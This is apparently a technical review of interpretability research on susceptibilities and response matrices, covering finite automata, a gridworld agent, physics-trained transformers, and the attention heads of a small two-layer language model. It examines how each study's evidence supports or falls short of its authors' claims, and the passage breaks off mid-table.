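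The experiments by Snikkers and colleagues use deterministic finite automata, which read a string once from left to right and never write. In the main test problem, an automaton must accept any string of As and Bs that contains an A, and any string of 0s and 1s that contains a 0. Each automaton has a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two spare states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The team measured 38,019 of these automata, all of which give the right answers on the test strings. They differ only in how they compute those answers, which is the kind of difference that interpretability methods are supposed to find.

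One such difference is whether a machine is path-separable, meaning that accepted and rejected strings never share a state after the start state. For instance, every accepted string might pass through $s_1$ and every rejected one through $s_2$. Such a machine can leave the start state only once the symbols read so far determine whether the string will be accepted.

Snikkers and colleagues prove that path separation leaves a mark on the response matrix. Take the block that pairs accepted strings with the table entries for states on the "reject" side. These runs never consult those entries, so the answer stays right however much the entries change. This means that $h_x$ is zero wherever the component loss is not, and the product $\phi_C h_x^2$ drops out of the covariance:

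$$\chi_x^C=-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,\,h_x^2-H]=\langle\phi_C\rangle\,\langle h_x^2\rangle+\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,H].$$

The string $x$ appears only in $\langle h_x^2\rangle$, so every column of the block is a multiple of the same list of numbers, the average squared errors, plus a constant. The block therefore has rank at most two, meaning that all its columns are combinations of the same two lists. This is a real restriction, because the block has ten columns if each side includes one spare state and only the next-state entries count as components.

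The numerical estimates agreed with the bound. They also supported the converse, which the theorem doesn't cover, and so suggested that an automaton in this collection is path-separable exactly when some division of its states gives two blocks of rank at most two. When Snikkers and colleagues reduced the whole collection to a two-dimensional map, the fully path-separable machines formed one large cluster.

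### What an unused part looks like

A low-rank block contains nonzero susceptibilities even though the runs never use its components. Suppose three accepted strings have average squared errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 when the whole table is noisy. For an unused table entry with $\langle\phi_C\rangle=0.02$ and $\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C,H]=-0.004$, the susceptibilities are $-0.002$, 0 and $+0.004$. The signs suggest that this entry supports the first string and opposes the third, but it plays no part in processing either.

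The same algebra applies to a transformer. If changing a head's weights leaves the loss on some tokens unchanged, the head's values for those tokens differ only through the contribution of the full chain, discussed under estimation. A non-zero susceptibility therefore doesn't prove that a head affects a token. Heads with no effect on a set of tokens should also have columns of the same shape for those tokens. Real heads seldom have exactly no effect, so in a language model the block of the matrix for these heads and tokens should be only approximately rank two.

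Before the paper was finished, Elliott and Murfet described the rank bound as a result about machines made of a controller and two subroutines. The controller checks whether a string consists of letters or digits, then passes it to the subroutine for that alphabet. The published theorem is about path separation, but its proof also covers this machine, because it requires only that the runs never use the entries. A string of As and Bs never reaches the digit subroutine, so the block that pairs letter strings with that subroutine's entries has rank at most two.

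### Interchangeable subroutines

The two subroutines of the controller machine do the same job on different alphabets. Swapping A with 0, B with 1 and $s_1$ with $s_2$ throughout its table leaves the table unchanged. Snikkers and colleagues prove that the response matrix then has the matching symmetry. For example, the susceptibility for the string BBA and the rule for "A in state $s_1$" equals the one for the string 110 and the rule for "0 in state $s_2$".

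Such a symmetry does not by itself show that a machine has two subroutines. A machine that treats letters and digits alike in every state is also symmetric, but its symmetry swaps only the symbols, not the states. Telling the two designs apart requires checking which rearrangement of the columns leaves the matrix unchanged.

Snikkers and colleagues also ran PCA on the whole collection, with each automaton's response matrix as one point. Swapping a machine's symbols reflected its point across one axis, and swapping both symbols and states reflected it across another. Machines with one of these symmetries lay on the corresponding axis. We would expect this from the theorem if the susceptibilities were exact, because the collection contains every machine's mirror image and PCA respects that symmetry. The plot is mainly evidence that the sampling was accurate enough to preserve the symmetry.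 It also shows that the differences between machines and their mirror images account for a large share of the variation in the collection, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

Both theorems hold at any inverse temperature, and neither needs an invertible Hessian. Both require a machine that is exactly right on every string in a finite set after a fixed number of steps. The rank bound also assumes that noise in a rule has no effect on steps that don't use the rule. The symmetry theorem assumes that relabelling a noisy machine and then running it gives the same result as running it and then relabelling, and that relabelling leaves the string frequencies and the prior unchanged. The noise simulator in *Programs as Singularities* satisfies the rank bound's assumption but not the symmetry theorem's assumption about running and relabelling, because its noise depends on the order in which the rules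 are stored. Snikkers and colleagues therefore built another simulator that satisfies both.

A trained transformer meets none of these conditions exactly. It never predicts every token correctly, and all of its heads run on every input. The theorems still prove that two systems with identical behaviour can have visibly different response matrices, and that this difference can correspond to a difference in how they compute.

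### An agent in a gridworld

The same possibility arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its regret is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) replaces the loss in the posterior with the regret, and proves that the local learning coefficient (LLC) of the regret governs where the posterior concentrates. The trade-off between fit and complexity becomes one between regret and complexity, so the theory predicts a progression from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In experiments in a gridworld, a small grid on which an agent moves from square to square, the agent's regret fell in sudden steps as it learned, and the estimated LLC jumped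 at the same times.

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) make the same substitution in the susceptibility. This is natural if regret is an average over starting positions, because giving one position more weight then changes the regret linearly, just as giving one token more weight changes a language model's loss. The covariance identity carries over without change. They studied a simple gridworld in which the agent develops in stages, and report that susceptibilities revealed features of this development that the policy alone does not show.

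This is possible because the loss landscape can have a different shape around networks with the same outputs. In the toy network with output $abx$, the settings $a=1$, $b=1$ and $a=2$, $b=1/2$ give the same output. But with loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ and $b$ fixed, the curvature in $a$ is 1 at the first setting and 1/4 at the second.

The two networks in this example differ only by a rescaling, which is not an interesting difference. A feature that appears in the susceptibilities but not in the policy could reflect a real difference in how the agent works, or an unimportant one like this. Telling which requires other evidence, such as a change to the agent's internal activity that has the predicted effect on its behaviour. Finite automata avoid this difficulty because anyone can read their tables.

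### Networks trained on physical data

Hitchcock and colleagues trained networks on simulated physics, where the laws that generate the data are known. Neither Murfet nor Hoogland is an author, although Hitchcock has worked with Hoogland on sampling, so the study comes closer than most to an outside test. The observable is the loss of the whole network on a dataset in the first experiment, and a component loss for all the attention heads together in the second, so the study does not test whether susceptibilities can distinguish one component from another.

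The first network, a transformer with about 15 million weights, learned the 16-by-16 grids mentioned under the definition, which all percolate: occupied sites connect the bottom to the top. It predicts the sites one after another, starting from the bottom row. The training data mix occupation probabilities $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6. With $K(x)$ for the number of occupied sites in grid $x$, the loss on grids with parameter $h$ changes at the rate

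$$\frac{\partial L^h}{\partial h}=\frac{1}{h(1-h)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{x}\big[K(x),\,\ell(x,w)\big],$$

where the covariance runs over grids. The susceptibility is then minus the covariance, over sampled networks, of this rate with the observable $L^h$.

Most sites don't affect whether a grid percolates, so Hitchcock and colleagues made a second measurement that counts only the losses at critical sites. A site is critical if, given the network's input so far, it must be occupied for the grid to percolate. Because the rules of the system are known, a program can find these sites exactly. It empties the site and fills every later one, and the site is critical if no cluster then spans the grid.

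The overall susceptibility was negative for $h$ below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above that. It shrank towards zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this pattern as the network first fitting the middle of the range and then the rest. The critical-site susceptibility was positive throughout and largest at small $h$, which they took to mean that grids with small $h$ make percolation easier to learn.

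They tested that prediction by retraining the network on data weighted towards small or large values of $h$. Each network received the lower half of a grid and completed the upper half. The score was the height of the tallest cluster, averaged over 16,384 grids drawn from the same mixture for every network. Networks trained mostly on small $h$ learned to produce percolating grids sooner, and those trained mostly on large $h$ learned later. This is good evidence that the measurement was useful, because the result could easily have been the opposite.

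Three simpler quantities did less well. The ordinary loss did not rise or fall steadily with $h$, and the size of its gradient was noisy. The alignment between the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the critical-site loss ranked the values of $h$ consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning to percolate. The comparison leaves out an even simpler candidate, the number of critical sites in a typical grid. When few sites are occupied, a spanning cluster has fewer alternative routes, so grids with small $h$ probably have more critical sites. If so, counting them could have given the same prediction without a neural network.

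The explanation of the signs is less secure than the retraining result. Hitchcock and colleagues estimate only the covariance and leave out a term of order $1/n$, which arises because the observable $L^h$ itself changes with $h$ and may not be small in comparison. For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$, trained to $w=0.475$, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-h)^2$. With their settings ($n\beta=50$ and $\gamma=0.5$) and $h=0.55$, the covariance part of the susceptibility is $-1.47\times10^{-5}$ and the omitted term is $+1.49\times10^{-5}$, so the average loss rises with $h$ even though the estimate is negative. The transformer is much more complicated and also receives $h$ as an input, so the example doesn't show that its signs are wrong, but it does show that the covariance alone isn't enough to tell where the average loss is lowest.

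Percolation also has a known critical point at $h\approx0.593$, just inside the training range, where spanning clusters first appear on an infinite grid. The susceptibilities showed nothing unusual there, but a grid of 256 sites has no sharp transition, so this result is weak evidence for or against the method.

In the second experiment, a transformer with about 433,000 weights predicts how 64 particles in a box will move under gravity as they collide. Hitchcock and colleagues chose the total collision force as the quantity for reweighting the data, since they can compute it exactly from how far the particles overlap. Early in training, the attention heads' susceptibility to this force was positive, meaning that more collisions in the data would raise the heads' average excess loss. This susceptibility turned negative just as the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility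 of the whole network stayed flat.

The agreement in timing is a real check because the error on colliding particles is measured separately, but it is weaker evidence that the method can locate a function in a network. Particles in this design can exchange information only through the attention heads, so the heads had to be involved in resolving collisions whatever the susceptibilities showed. Measuring the other layers in the same way would have tested whether the signal is specific to the heads.

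Both experiments used a much weaker Gaussian pull than *Structural Inference*. The ratio $\gamma/n\beta$, the curvature below which the pull dominates, was 0.01 for percolation and 0.0007 for the particles, compared with 10 for the small language model. Hitchcock and colleagues used RMSProp-SGLD, checked that independent chains settled at the same loss, and estimated errors from 12 and 16 chains. They did not systematically study how the results depend on the settings.

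These tests show that susceptibilities can recover structure that is known by other means, but each omits part of what researchers do with language models. The magnets and Turing machines have known parts but no weights trained by gradient descent, while the physics experiments used trained networks but did not compare one head with another. Researchers could combine known parts with a comparison of heads by using a transformer whose heads carry out a known algorithm. They could then compare the columns of its response matrix with the documented function of each head. Software for compiling simple programs into transformer weights already exists.

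## Attention heads and text patterns in a small language model

The small language model that Baker and colleagues studied allows something closer to such a test, because Wang and colleagues had already labelled its attention heads by other means. These labels are less certain than the rules of a Turing machine, which anyone can read, but they let us check whether the response matrix groups heads with the same function.

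The model has two layers of eight attention heads each. It trained for about 50,000 steps on a filtered part of the Pile, with a batch of 100 texts per step. Each head's name gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 0:1 is in the first layer and head 1:6 is in the second.

### Labels for sixteen heads

To find out what a head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with the output's average over the data, a milder form of ablation than setting it to zero. They collected the 1,000 tokens on which the loss rose most, and a program sorted these tokens into four kinds of pattern. They usually labeled the head after the most common kind, and checked the labels by reading examples. For some heads they also relied on attention, the proportion in which a head draws on each position in the text. A previous-token head, for instance, attends almost entirely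 to the token before the current one.

| Label | Heads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | attends to "Prior" at the position of "Art" |
| Current-token | 0:5 | attends to "Art" at the position of "Art" |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | "Prior Art ... Prior" makes "Art" more likely |
| Bracket-matching | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | an opening bracket makes a closing one more likely |
| Other multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | "prevent" makes a later "from" more likely |

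An induction circuit consists of heads in both layers. Suppose a text contains "Prior Art" and, some lines later, "Prior" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Art" records that "Prior" came before it. In the second layer, an induction head at the later "Prior" attends to positions with a matching record, such as that of "Art", and raises the probability that "Art" comes next. The same mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in the training data.

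A multigram is a sequence of tokens that is common in the training data, with or without gaps. Head 1:0 matters for phrases such as "years ago" and "first-ever", and head 1:4 for "Associated Press" and "keep ... safe". No general rule covers these phrases, so the weights have to store each one.

Bracket-matching heads are multigram heads that mainly handle pairs in which an opening element requires a closing one. Head 1:5 handles brackets and quotation marks, which make up 98 per cent of its most affected tokens. Head 1:3 handles pairs such as "neither" and "nor", or "Why" and a question mark. Nested brackets seem to involve both layers. Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences by replacing what head 1:5 receives from the first-layer multigram heads with an average. This raised the loss when the brackets were nested, but by the end of training it had little effect when they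 were not.

Some of these labels are weaker than others. "Multigram" was originally the name for any head that fitted no other type. The program checked for repetitions before brackets, so a token that fitted both counted as a repetition. It recognised a bracket pattern in only 43 per cent of the tokens for head 1:3 and 23 per cent for head 0:7, although many of the other tokens for 0:7 looked similar to brackets on inspection. Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand the current-token head.

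### Learning coefficients of the heads

Wang and colleagues' study, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, mainly tested whether refined LLCs could be used to distinguish such heads. They estimated each head's coefficient at many points in training and grouped the resulting curves with a standard clustering algorithm. The groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, the heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower coefficients, and the heads with higher coefficients had more multigrams. One would expect this from a measure of complexity, because the induction rule is shorter than a list of phrases.

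Each layer had only eight curves, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, so the match in one model is limited evidence. They also trained three more copies of the model from different random starting weights. Using the groups fitted to the first copy, they sorted most heads in the others correctly. The exceptions included a previous-token head in one copy, which they placed with the current-token type.

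The induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same coefficient on the Pile, but 1:6 had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1:6 would matter more for the kinds of repetition common in code. Ablation supported this prediction, since the repetitions that depended most on 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on 1:7.

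Wang, Hoogland and Murfet worked on both studies, so the head labels did not come from an outside team. But the labels are based on ablation and attention, neither of which involves sampling from a posterior, so the method does not guarantee that the labels and the susceptibilities will agree.

### Principal components of the response matrix

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and measured each token's susceptibility for all sixteen heads at the end of training. They standardised each head's susceptibilities and ran a separate PCA for each layer. To interpret a principal component (PC), they took the tokens with the most extreme scores on it and counted how many matched each of six patterns.

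Half of the patterns concern a token's place in a word. For example, the model's tokenizer splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength", which are a word start, a word part and a word end. The other patterns are spacing (spaces, tabs and new lines), right delimiters such as closing brackets, and induction patterns. A token fits an induction pattern if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same text. To exclude pairs that are common in general, the pair counts only if the second token follows the first in at most 5 per cent of cases overall.

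| | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching |

PC1 has similar loadings on every head, so these percentages mean that all the heads in a layer respond to tokens in almost the same way. The average correlation between two heads' columns is about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Nearly all the differences between the heads are in the remaining variance, which is 4.66 per cent in layer 0 and 0.86 per cent in layer 1.

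PC2 explains 39 per cent of the variance not explained by PC1 in layer 0, and 45 per cent in layer 1. PC3 explains 16 and 13 per cent. If this variance were spread evenly over the seven directions other than PC1, each would explain 14 per cent. PC2 therefore stands out clearly among the differences between heads, even though it explains little of the total variance, and PC3 hardly stands out.

The names in the last column depend on the six patterns that Baker and colleagues chose, and with other categories the same tokens might have led to other names. The counts cover only the extreme tokens, so they give little information about the large majority in between. Whether a token is a word end depends on what follows it, which is not part of the model's input when it predicts that token.

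### Word segmentation

On PC1, word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters have positive scores, while word starts and spaces have negative ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that PC1, the strongest pattern in the matrix, reflects the model having learned where words begin and end. They note that infants face the same problem early in learning a language. However, the heads' loadings on PC1 are nearly equal, so there is no distinct group of heads to compare with the labels, and the interpretation depends only on the counts of patterns.

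The full chain adds a common term to every column, and this term could produce the same signs because it is high for tokens that noise makes much harder to predict. A disturbed network probably predicts something closer to the general frequencies of tokens. This makes it much worse at predicting tokens that are likely only in the right context, such as the end of "wavelength", a repeated name or a closing bracket. It has little effect on a space or the word "of", which are common everywhere, or on the first token of a new word, which is often hard to predict anyway.

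Individual tokens also fit this explanation. The tokens with the largest positive values for single heads included pieces of "wavelength" and "differences" and the "://" in web addresses. Those with the most negative values included spaces, "of", "on" and "and".

Baker and colleagues report that the correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss is very small. PC1 is therefore unlikely to just measure how well the model predicts each token. Noise could still have an effect, because it should change the loss relatively little for both common tokens, whose loss is low, and surprising words, whose loss is high.

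Both accounts can be true, since a network that predicts the ends of words from their beginnings has learned something about words. But if noise explains most of PC1, the heads' equal loadings on it are not evidence that they all take part in word segmentation.

### The induction circuit

PC2 can be compared with the labels because its loadings differ between heads. They are positive for the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5 and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and negative for the other eleven heads. Among the tokens with extreme scores, word ends are mostly positive and induction patterns mostly negative. Since negative susceptibility means expression, Baker and colleagues conclude that the induction circuit tends to express induction patterns and suppress word ends, while the other heads do the opposite.

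PC2 must be at right angles to PC1, whose loadings are nearly equal, so the loadings of PC2 must add up to roughly zero. Some heads would therefore have positive loadings and others negative ones whatever the model had learned. The evidence is in which heads share a sign. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a random division of each layer's heads would match the labels in both layers about once in 16,000 attempts.

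The result also held in the three other training runs, for which Wang and colleagues had identified the heads separately:

| Training run | Previous-token | Current-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

In each run, the heads in the table were the ones with positive loadings on PC2. This is the strongest evidence in the study. The heads have different numbers in different runs, so the result can't come from their place in the layer. Sampling noise is also an unlikely cause, because the right heads would have to appear by chance four times. Repeating the first model's analysis with ten fresh draws of tokens also gave nearly the same loadings, but that check varied only the tokens. Baker and colleagues found the same division of the second layer when they analysed responses to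 whole datasets throughout training, where PC2 explained 10.76 per cent of the variance.

It is less certain that PC2 corresponds to the induction circuit in both layers. Baker and colleagues count the current-token head as part of the circuit, citing the earlier study by Wang and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as previous-token heads working with induction heads, and they treat the current-token head separately. They found that its connection with the second-layer multigram heads became much stronger for a time during training. In layer 0, PC2 could equally well separate heads that attend to a fixed position from heads that store phrases. In layer 1, the division between induction heads and the rest does not depend on whether the current-token head belongs to the circuit.

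"Expression" also means less here than the word suggests, because PC2 is a small correction to PC1. Suppose a token in an induction pattern scores one standard deviation above average on PC1 and three below average on PC2. Suppose also that the two induction heads share one loading on PC2 and the other six heads in the layer share another. The token's standardised susceptibility is then about 0.67 for the induction heads and 1.10 for the others. All eight values are positive, so by the usual rule every head suppresses the token, including the two that help to predict it.

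Baker and colleagues compared induction tokens in patents with all patent tokens. For the second-layer multigram heads, the values for induction tokens were clearly shifted in the positive direction. The values for head 1:6, an induction head, shifted the same way but less. The finding is therefore that, compared with multigram heads, induction heads suppress repetitions less or express them more.

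Induction heads may not be as important in larger models as they are in this one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared heads in 12 language models that had to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole, mattered more for this than induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads earlier in training. A response matrix for a larger model may therefore need a different set of labels. Baker and colleagues do not expect PCA to be enough for larger models, which learn more complex patterns.

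### Bracket matching

The interpretation of PC3 has less support. Right delimiters are common among its negative tokens in both layers, but otherwise the patterns differ more between the layers than they do for PC1 and PC2. Five of the sixteen heads have positive loadings, including all three bracket-matching heads. Five heads picked at random would include all three about once in 56 attempts. That would be fairly good evidence if it confirmed a single prediction made in advance, but the researchers could look for a match among several components and patterns.

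Head 1:4 also has a positive loading, although it is labelled a multigram head. Baker and colleagues suggest that some of its phrases resemble brackets, such as the "://" in a web address and the slash that follows later, and that other patterns in PC3 might also explain the loading. The first suggestion relies on a very loose definition of a bracket, since almost any phrase with a gap has an opening part and a closing part.

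They conclude that PC3 is somewhat related to bracket matching, though less clearly than PC2 is to the induction circuit. This seems about right, because PC3 explains only 0.11 per cent of the variance in layer 1, barely more than the directions after it, and the result for four training runs concerns only PC2. A better test would use the difference between heads 1:5 and 1:3. If PC3 reflects what these heads do, closing brackets should distinguish 1:5 from the other heads, and "nor" after "neither" should distinguish 1:3.

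### The same token in different contexts

Per-token susceptibilities depend on how a text uses a token, as the two clusters for "to" in scientific papers showed. In text from Hacker News, a discussion site, slashes had positive susceptibilities for head 1:7 when they were part of web addresses and negative ones when they separated alternatives, as in "saving/committing". In a collection of company emails, slashes in web addresses again had positive values, while slashes in dates such as "11/09/2000" had mostly slightly negative ones.

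This shows that the measurement depends on more than the token's identity. It doesn't show that head 1:7 treats the two uses differently, because the second-layer heads have almost the same columns and most of the others probably contain a similar split. The effect of noise could also explain the signs here, because a slash is easy to predict from context in a web address but usually hard to predict between two alternatives.

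Average susceptibilities also rise with context length, and from about ten tokens onwards they rise fastest for the second-layer multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5. Baker and colleagues say they lack a full explanation, but they note that longer texts contain more repetitions, which these heads seem to suppress. The common term could also contribute, since it is larger for heads with a high refined LLC, such as those with many multigrams. If this term grows with context length, raw values will rise fastest for those heads even without any special connection to repetition. Comparing repeated and unrepeated tokens at the same position in a text would separate the two effects.

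One can also trace a head's response to a whole dataset to single tokens. The previous-token head 0:1 had a susceptibility of about $-0.05$ for computer code, while head 0:0 had a slightly positive one. In a sample of about 163,000 tokens of code, Baker and colleagues found that the space token contributed most to the negative values of both heads. It occurred 43,000 times, with an average susceptibility of $-1.89$ for 0:1 and $-1.49$ for 0:0.

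They call this a primary reason for the difference between the two heads, but it accounts for only about 17,000 of the 60,000 gap between the heads' negative totals. The two heads' raw values are also hard to compare because the ratio $Z_C/Z$ is missing.

A response near zero can also hide large responses to individual tokens. On ordinary web pages, the positive values of head 0:0 added up to 128,026 and the negative ones to $-130,095$, so they almost cancelled. Web pages are a large part of the Pile, so adding more changes the training data very little.

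### Comparison with ablation and direct effects

Most of the head labels came from ablation. But for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on computer code and mathematics problems, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between ablation's effects on individual tokens and susceptibilities.

They see the low correlation as a sign that susceptibilities provide additional information. In their example from a legal text, repeated phrases stand out among the positive susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in the ablation results or the losses. Ablation may also miss part of what a head does, because other heads can partly compensate for its removal.

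But a low correlation with ablation may also mean that susceptibilities don't measure what a head contributes to a prediction. Random numbers would have no correlation with ablation either. The result shows that susceptibilities are not redundant with ablation, but it can't show that the additional information is about the head.

The variance figures support the second reading, at least for this comparison. PC1 accounts for 99.14 per cent of the variance in layer 1, so the column of any head in that layer must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with PC1. The susceptibilities of head 1:2 therefore mostly reflect a profile it shares with the other heads in the layer. The effect of ablating 1:2 is specific to that head, so there is little reason to expect it to agree with the susceptibilities.

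For the same reason, the comparison provides little information about PC2, which contains the evidence for the induction circuit. Neither of the tested heads is part of that circuit. It would be more useful to subtract the average over the heads in a layer from each token's values and then compare the results for heads 1:6 and 1:7 with the effects of ablation. If the remaining values for these heads were most negative for the tokens that ablation harms most, that would directly support the expression label.

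Ablation and small changes to the weights give similar results for how much each head matters overall, but different results for which tokens it matters for. Wang and colleagues also ablated each head by replacing its output with its output on another text. Ranking the heads by the resulting rise in loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by refined LLC at the end of training.

Baker and colleagues compared the heads with prediction and suppression neurons, which mainly raise or lower the probabilities of particular tokens. For this, they used each head's direct effect on the model's predictions, which can be calculated from the weights by multiplying the head's output matrix by the matrix that turns the network's final state into scores for each token. If expression meant prediction in this sense, tokens with negative susceptibility should receive a positive direct effect.

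For each head, the researchers plotted every token's average susceptibility against its average direct effect. The relation was very weak in all sixteen heads, and the slope was positive for some and negative for others, so they reject the idea of a simple connection between the two measures.

Such a connection would have been hard to detect with this test, because the test averaged over every context in which a token occurs. For example, "to" has positive values in some contexts and negative values in others, but the test gave it a single number. The direct effect was also an average over all the dimensions of a head's output, where positive and negative contributions can cancel. The weights alone also cannot show which token an induction head will favour, since that depends on the text it attends to. The test therefore rules out a simple relation between averages, but there may still be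 a relation within particular contexts.

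## How the map changes during training

These comparisons all used the finished network, but researchers can also measure the response matrix at earlier checkpoints and follow how it changes. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) did this for the same small model in *Embryology of a Language Model* and drew the results as pictures. They compare the pictures to stages of an embryo's growth, with tokens in place of cells and susceptibilities in place of gene activity. Three of the four researchers also worked on *Structural Inference*.

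### From susceptibilities to a picture

As before, each token in its context is a point whose coordinates are its susceptibilities for the sixteen heads. Wang and Baker's team took 20,000 tokens from each of thirteen datasets, 260,000 in all. They put all sixteen heads in one table and standardised each head's column, whereas the PCA in *Structural Inference* treated the two layers separately.

Sixteen dimensions can't be plotted directly, so the team used UMAP, which draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours (45 in this study), then arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together and other points move apart. The resulting plot usually shows reliably which points are near each other, but the distances between far-apart groups mean little. UMAP also tends to spread points out evenly, so a tightly packed group can look as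 large as a loose one.

The colours show eight kinds of pattern: the six from the earlier PCA (with left delimiters now included as well as right ones), formatting marks such as full stops, and numbers. UMAP places the points using only their susceptibilities, not their colours. If tokens of one colour lie together, the heads respond to them in similar ways. The categories are broad. For instance, "word end" includes whole words such as "the" when the space before them is a separate token.

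The pictures show four checkpoints, chosen to match stages of training that earlier work on this model had identified from its learning coefficient:

| Step | Learned since the previous checkpoint | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Common pairs of tokens | A long, thin body with mixed colours |
| 9,000 | Multigrams; previous-token heads begin to form | A separate group of spacing tokens |
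| 17,500 | Induction heads begin to form | A thicker body with bands of colour |
| 49,900 | Main change not identified | The spacing group joined to the body as a fin |

### The main axis

The body's long axis follows the first principal component (PC1). Tokens at one end have positive susceptibilities for all the heads, and those at the other end have negative ones. PC1 explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training.

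Standardising the columns fixes the total variance. The share of it outside PC1 grew about fourfold, from 1.19 to 4.81 per cent, so the columns of the sixteen heads became less alike. This would be expected if the heads were specialising, but sampling noise that differs between heads would also add to the share.

Between steps 900 and 9,000, word ends moved towards the positive side of PC1 and word starts towards the negative side. One passage in the paper places word starts near the positive side, but the averages and the PCA both put them near the negative side. Either word segmentation or the effect of noise throughout the network could produce this movement as the model learns to complete words, so it doesn't show which of the two PC1 reflects.

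### Induction patterns move apart

At step 9,000 the colours were still mixed across the width of the body. By step 17,500 the body was thicker, with induction patterns along one side and word ends along the other. The width follows PC2, so the change doesn't depend on UMAP. Between these two checkpoints, PC2's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Histograms of PC2 values also show these tokens extending further along PC2 relative to other tokens, which suggests that the larger share doesn't just reflect more variety among them.

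The timing agrees with measurements that don't use susceptibilities. Earlier studies tracked how strongly the induction heads attend to the token that followed a previous occurrence of the current one, and how much the model's predictions improve with more context. Both measures changed mostly during the same stage. The link between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthened more gradually, starting at about step 2,000, and its pace changed clearly near step 8,500.

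Wang and colleagues conclude that the thickening is a direct consequence of the induction circuit, which they say expresses repetitions while the rest of the network tends to suppress them. The loadings support a weaker claim. In the combined table, PC2 is broadly positive for first-layer heads and negative for second-layer heads. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest positive loadings, and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in their layer. A token's position across the body therefore depends largely on whether its first-layer values are higher than its second-layer values. The circuit affects this contrast but does not account for all of it. The separate PCA of each layer is better evidence for the circuit, because there the induction heads had the opposite sign from the multigram heads.

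The signs of the susceptibilities also fit this explanation poorly. Averaged over induction patterns, the susceptibilities in both layers were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and then rapidly at some point before step 10,000. *Patterning*, a later paper by Wang and Murfet, notes that the raw values are all positive once the circuit has formed, so the heads differ in magnitude, not sign. Any expression by the induction heads is therefore again only relative to the other heads.

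The common term from the full chain could explain this rise, because that term should grow for repetitions once the model uses context to predict them. If so, the average is a useful sign of when the model learned to use repetition, but it indicates little about which heads are responsible. *Patterning* describes PC2 as a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, which fits the loadings better than equating PC2 with the circuit.

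### The spacing fin

The most unexpected feature is a shape formed by spacing tokens, which the researchers call the spacing fin. Early in training, these tokens were spread evenly along the body. From about step 1,000, their average susceptibility fell in both layers, and many moved towards the negative end. At step 9,000, some had formed a group separate from the body. By step 17,500, this group had joined the body on the side nearer the negative end, next to ordinary single spaces. Later it also joined on the other side, next to new lines.

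The tokens in the fin all come just after a run of spacing tokens. The runs get longer on average with distance from the body, and some tokens at the edge follow hundreds of spaces. The longest run in the sample was 665 tokens. Researchers already knew about the induction circuit, but nobody had described a structure like the fin in this model before.

Wang and colleagues also checked the effect of run length without UMAP. They averaged each head's susceptibility over spacing tokens preceded by at least n other spacing tokens, and raised n from 1 to 80. The averages changed with n, which shows that the heads' susceptibilities contain information about run length. The fin is absent at step 900, which suggests that it depends on what the network has learned and not only on the unusual text.

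They infer that the model has developed a structure, possibly spread over many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, but they say they can't yet explain how it works. "Counting" may be too strong, because a network can respond to the length of a run of spaces without keeping a count. For example, if a head spread its attention evenly over the last 100 tokens, spaces would make up 10 per cent of its input after a run of ten and 50 per cent after a run of fifty. Its output would change smoothly with run length, but would barely differ between eight spaces and nine.

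Researchers could test this on computer code, since programmers often indent lines by multiples of four spaces. If the model keeps a count, it should give a higher probability to a run ending after eight spaces than after seven or nine. Researchers could then ablate individual heads to find out which ones this ability depends on.

The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The model's tokenizer often treats a space as a separate token, so spacing tokens are common. In some datasets, such as computer code, they are the most frequent of the eight patterns. If the tokenizer combined long runs of spaces into single tokens, the model would benefit much less from learning about their length.

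### Principal components of whole trajectories

Baker and colleagues had already studied changes during training with a linear method. They measured each head's response to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. Each row of their table was one dataset at one checkpoint, so the rows for a dataset trace a path, or trajectory, through sixteen-dimensional space. They standardised the columns and ran PCA on all the trajectories together:

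| | Variance | Heads with strong loadings |
|---|---|---|
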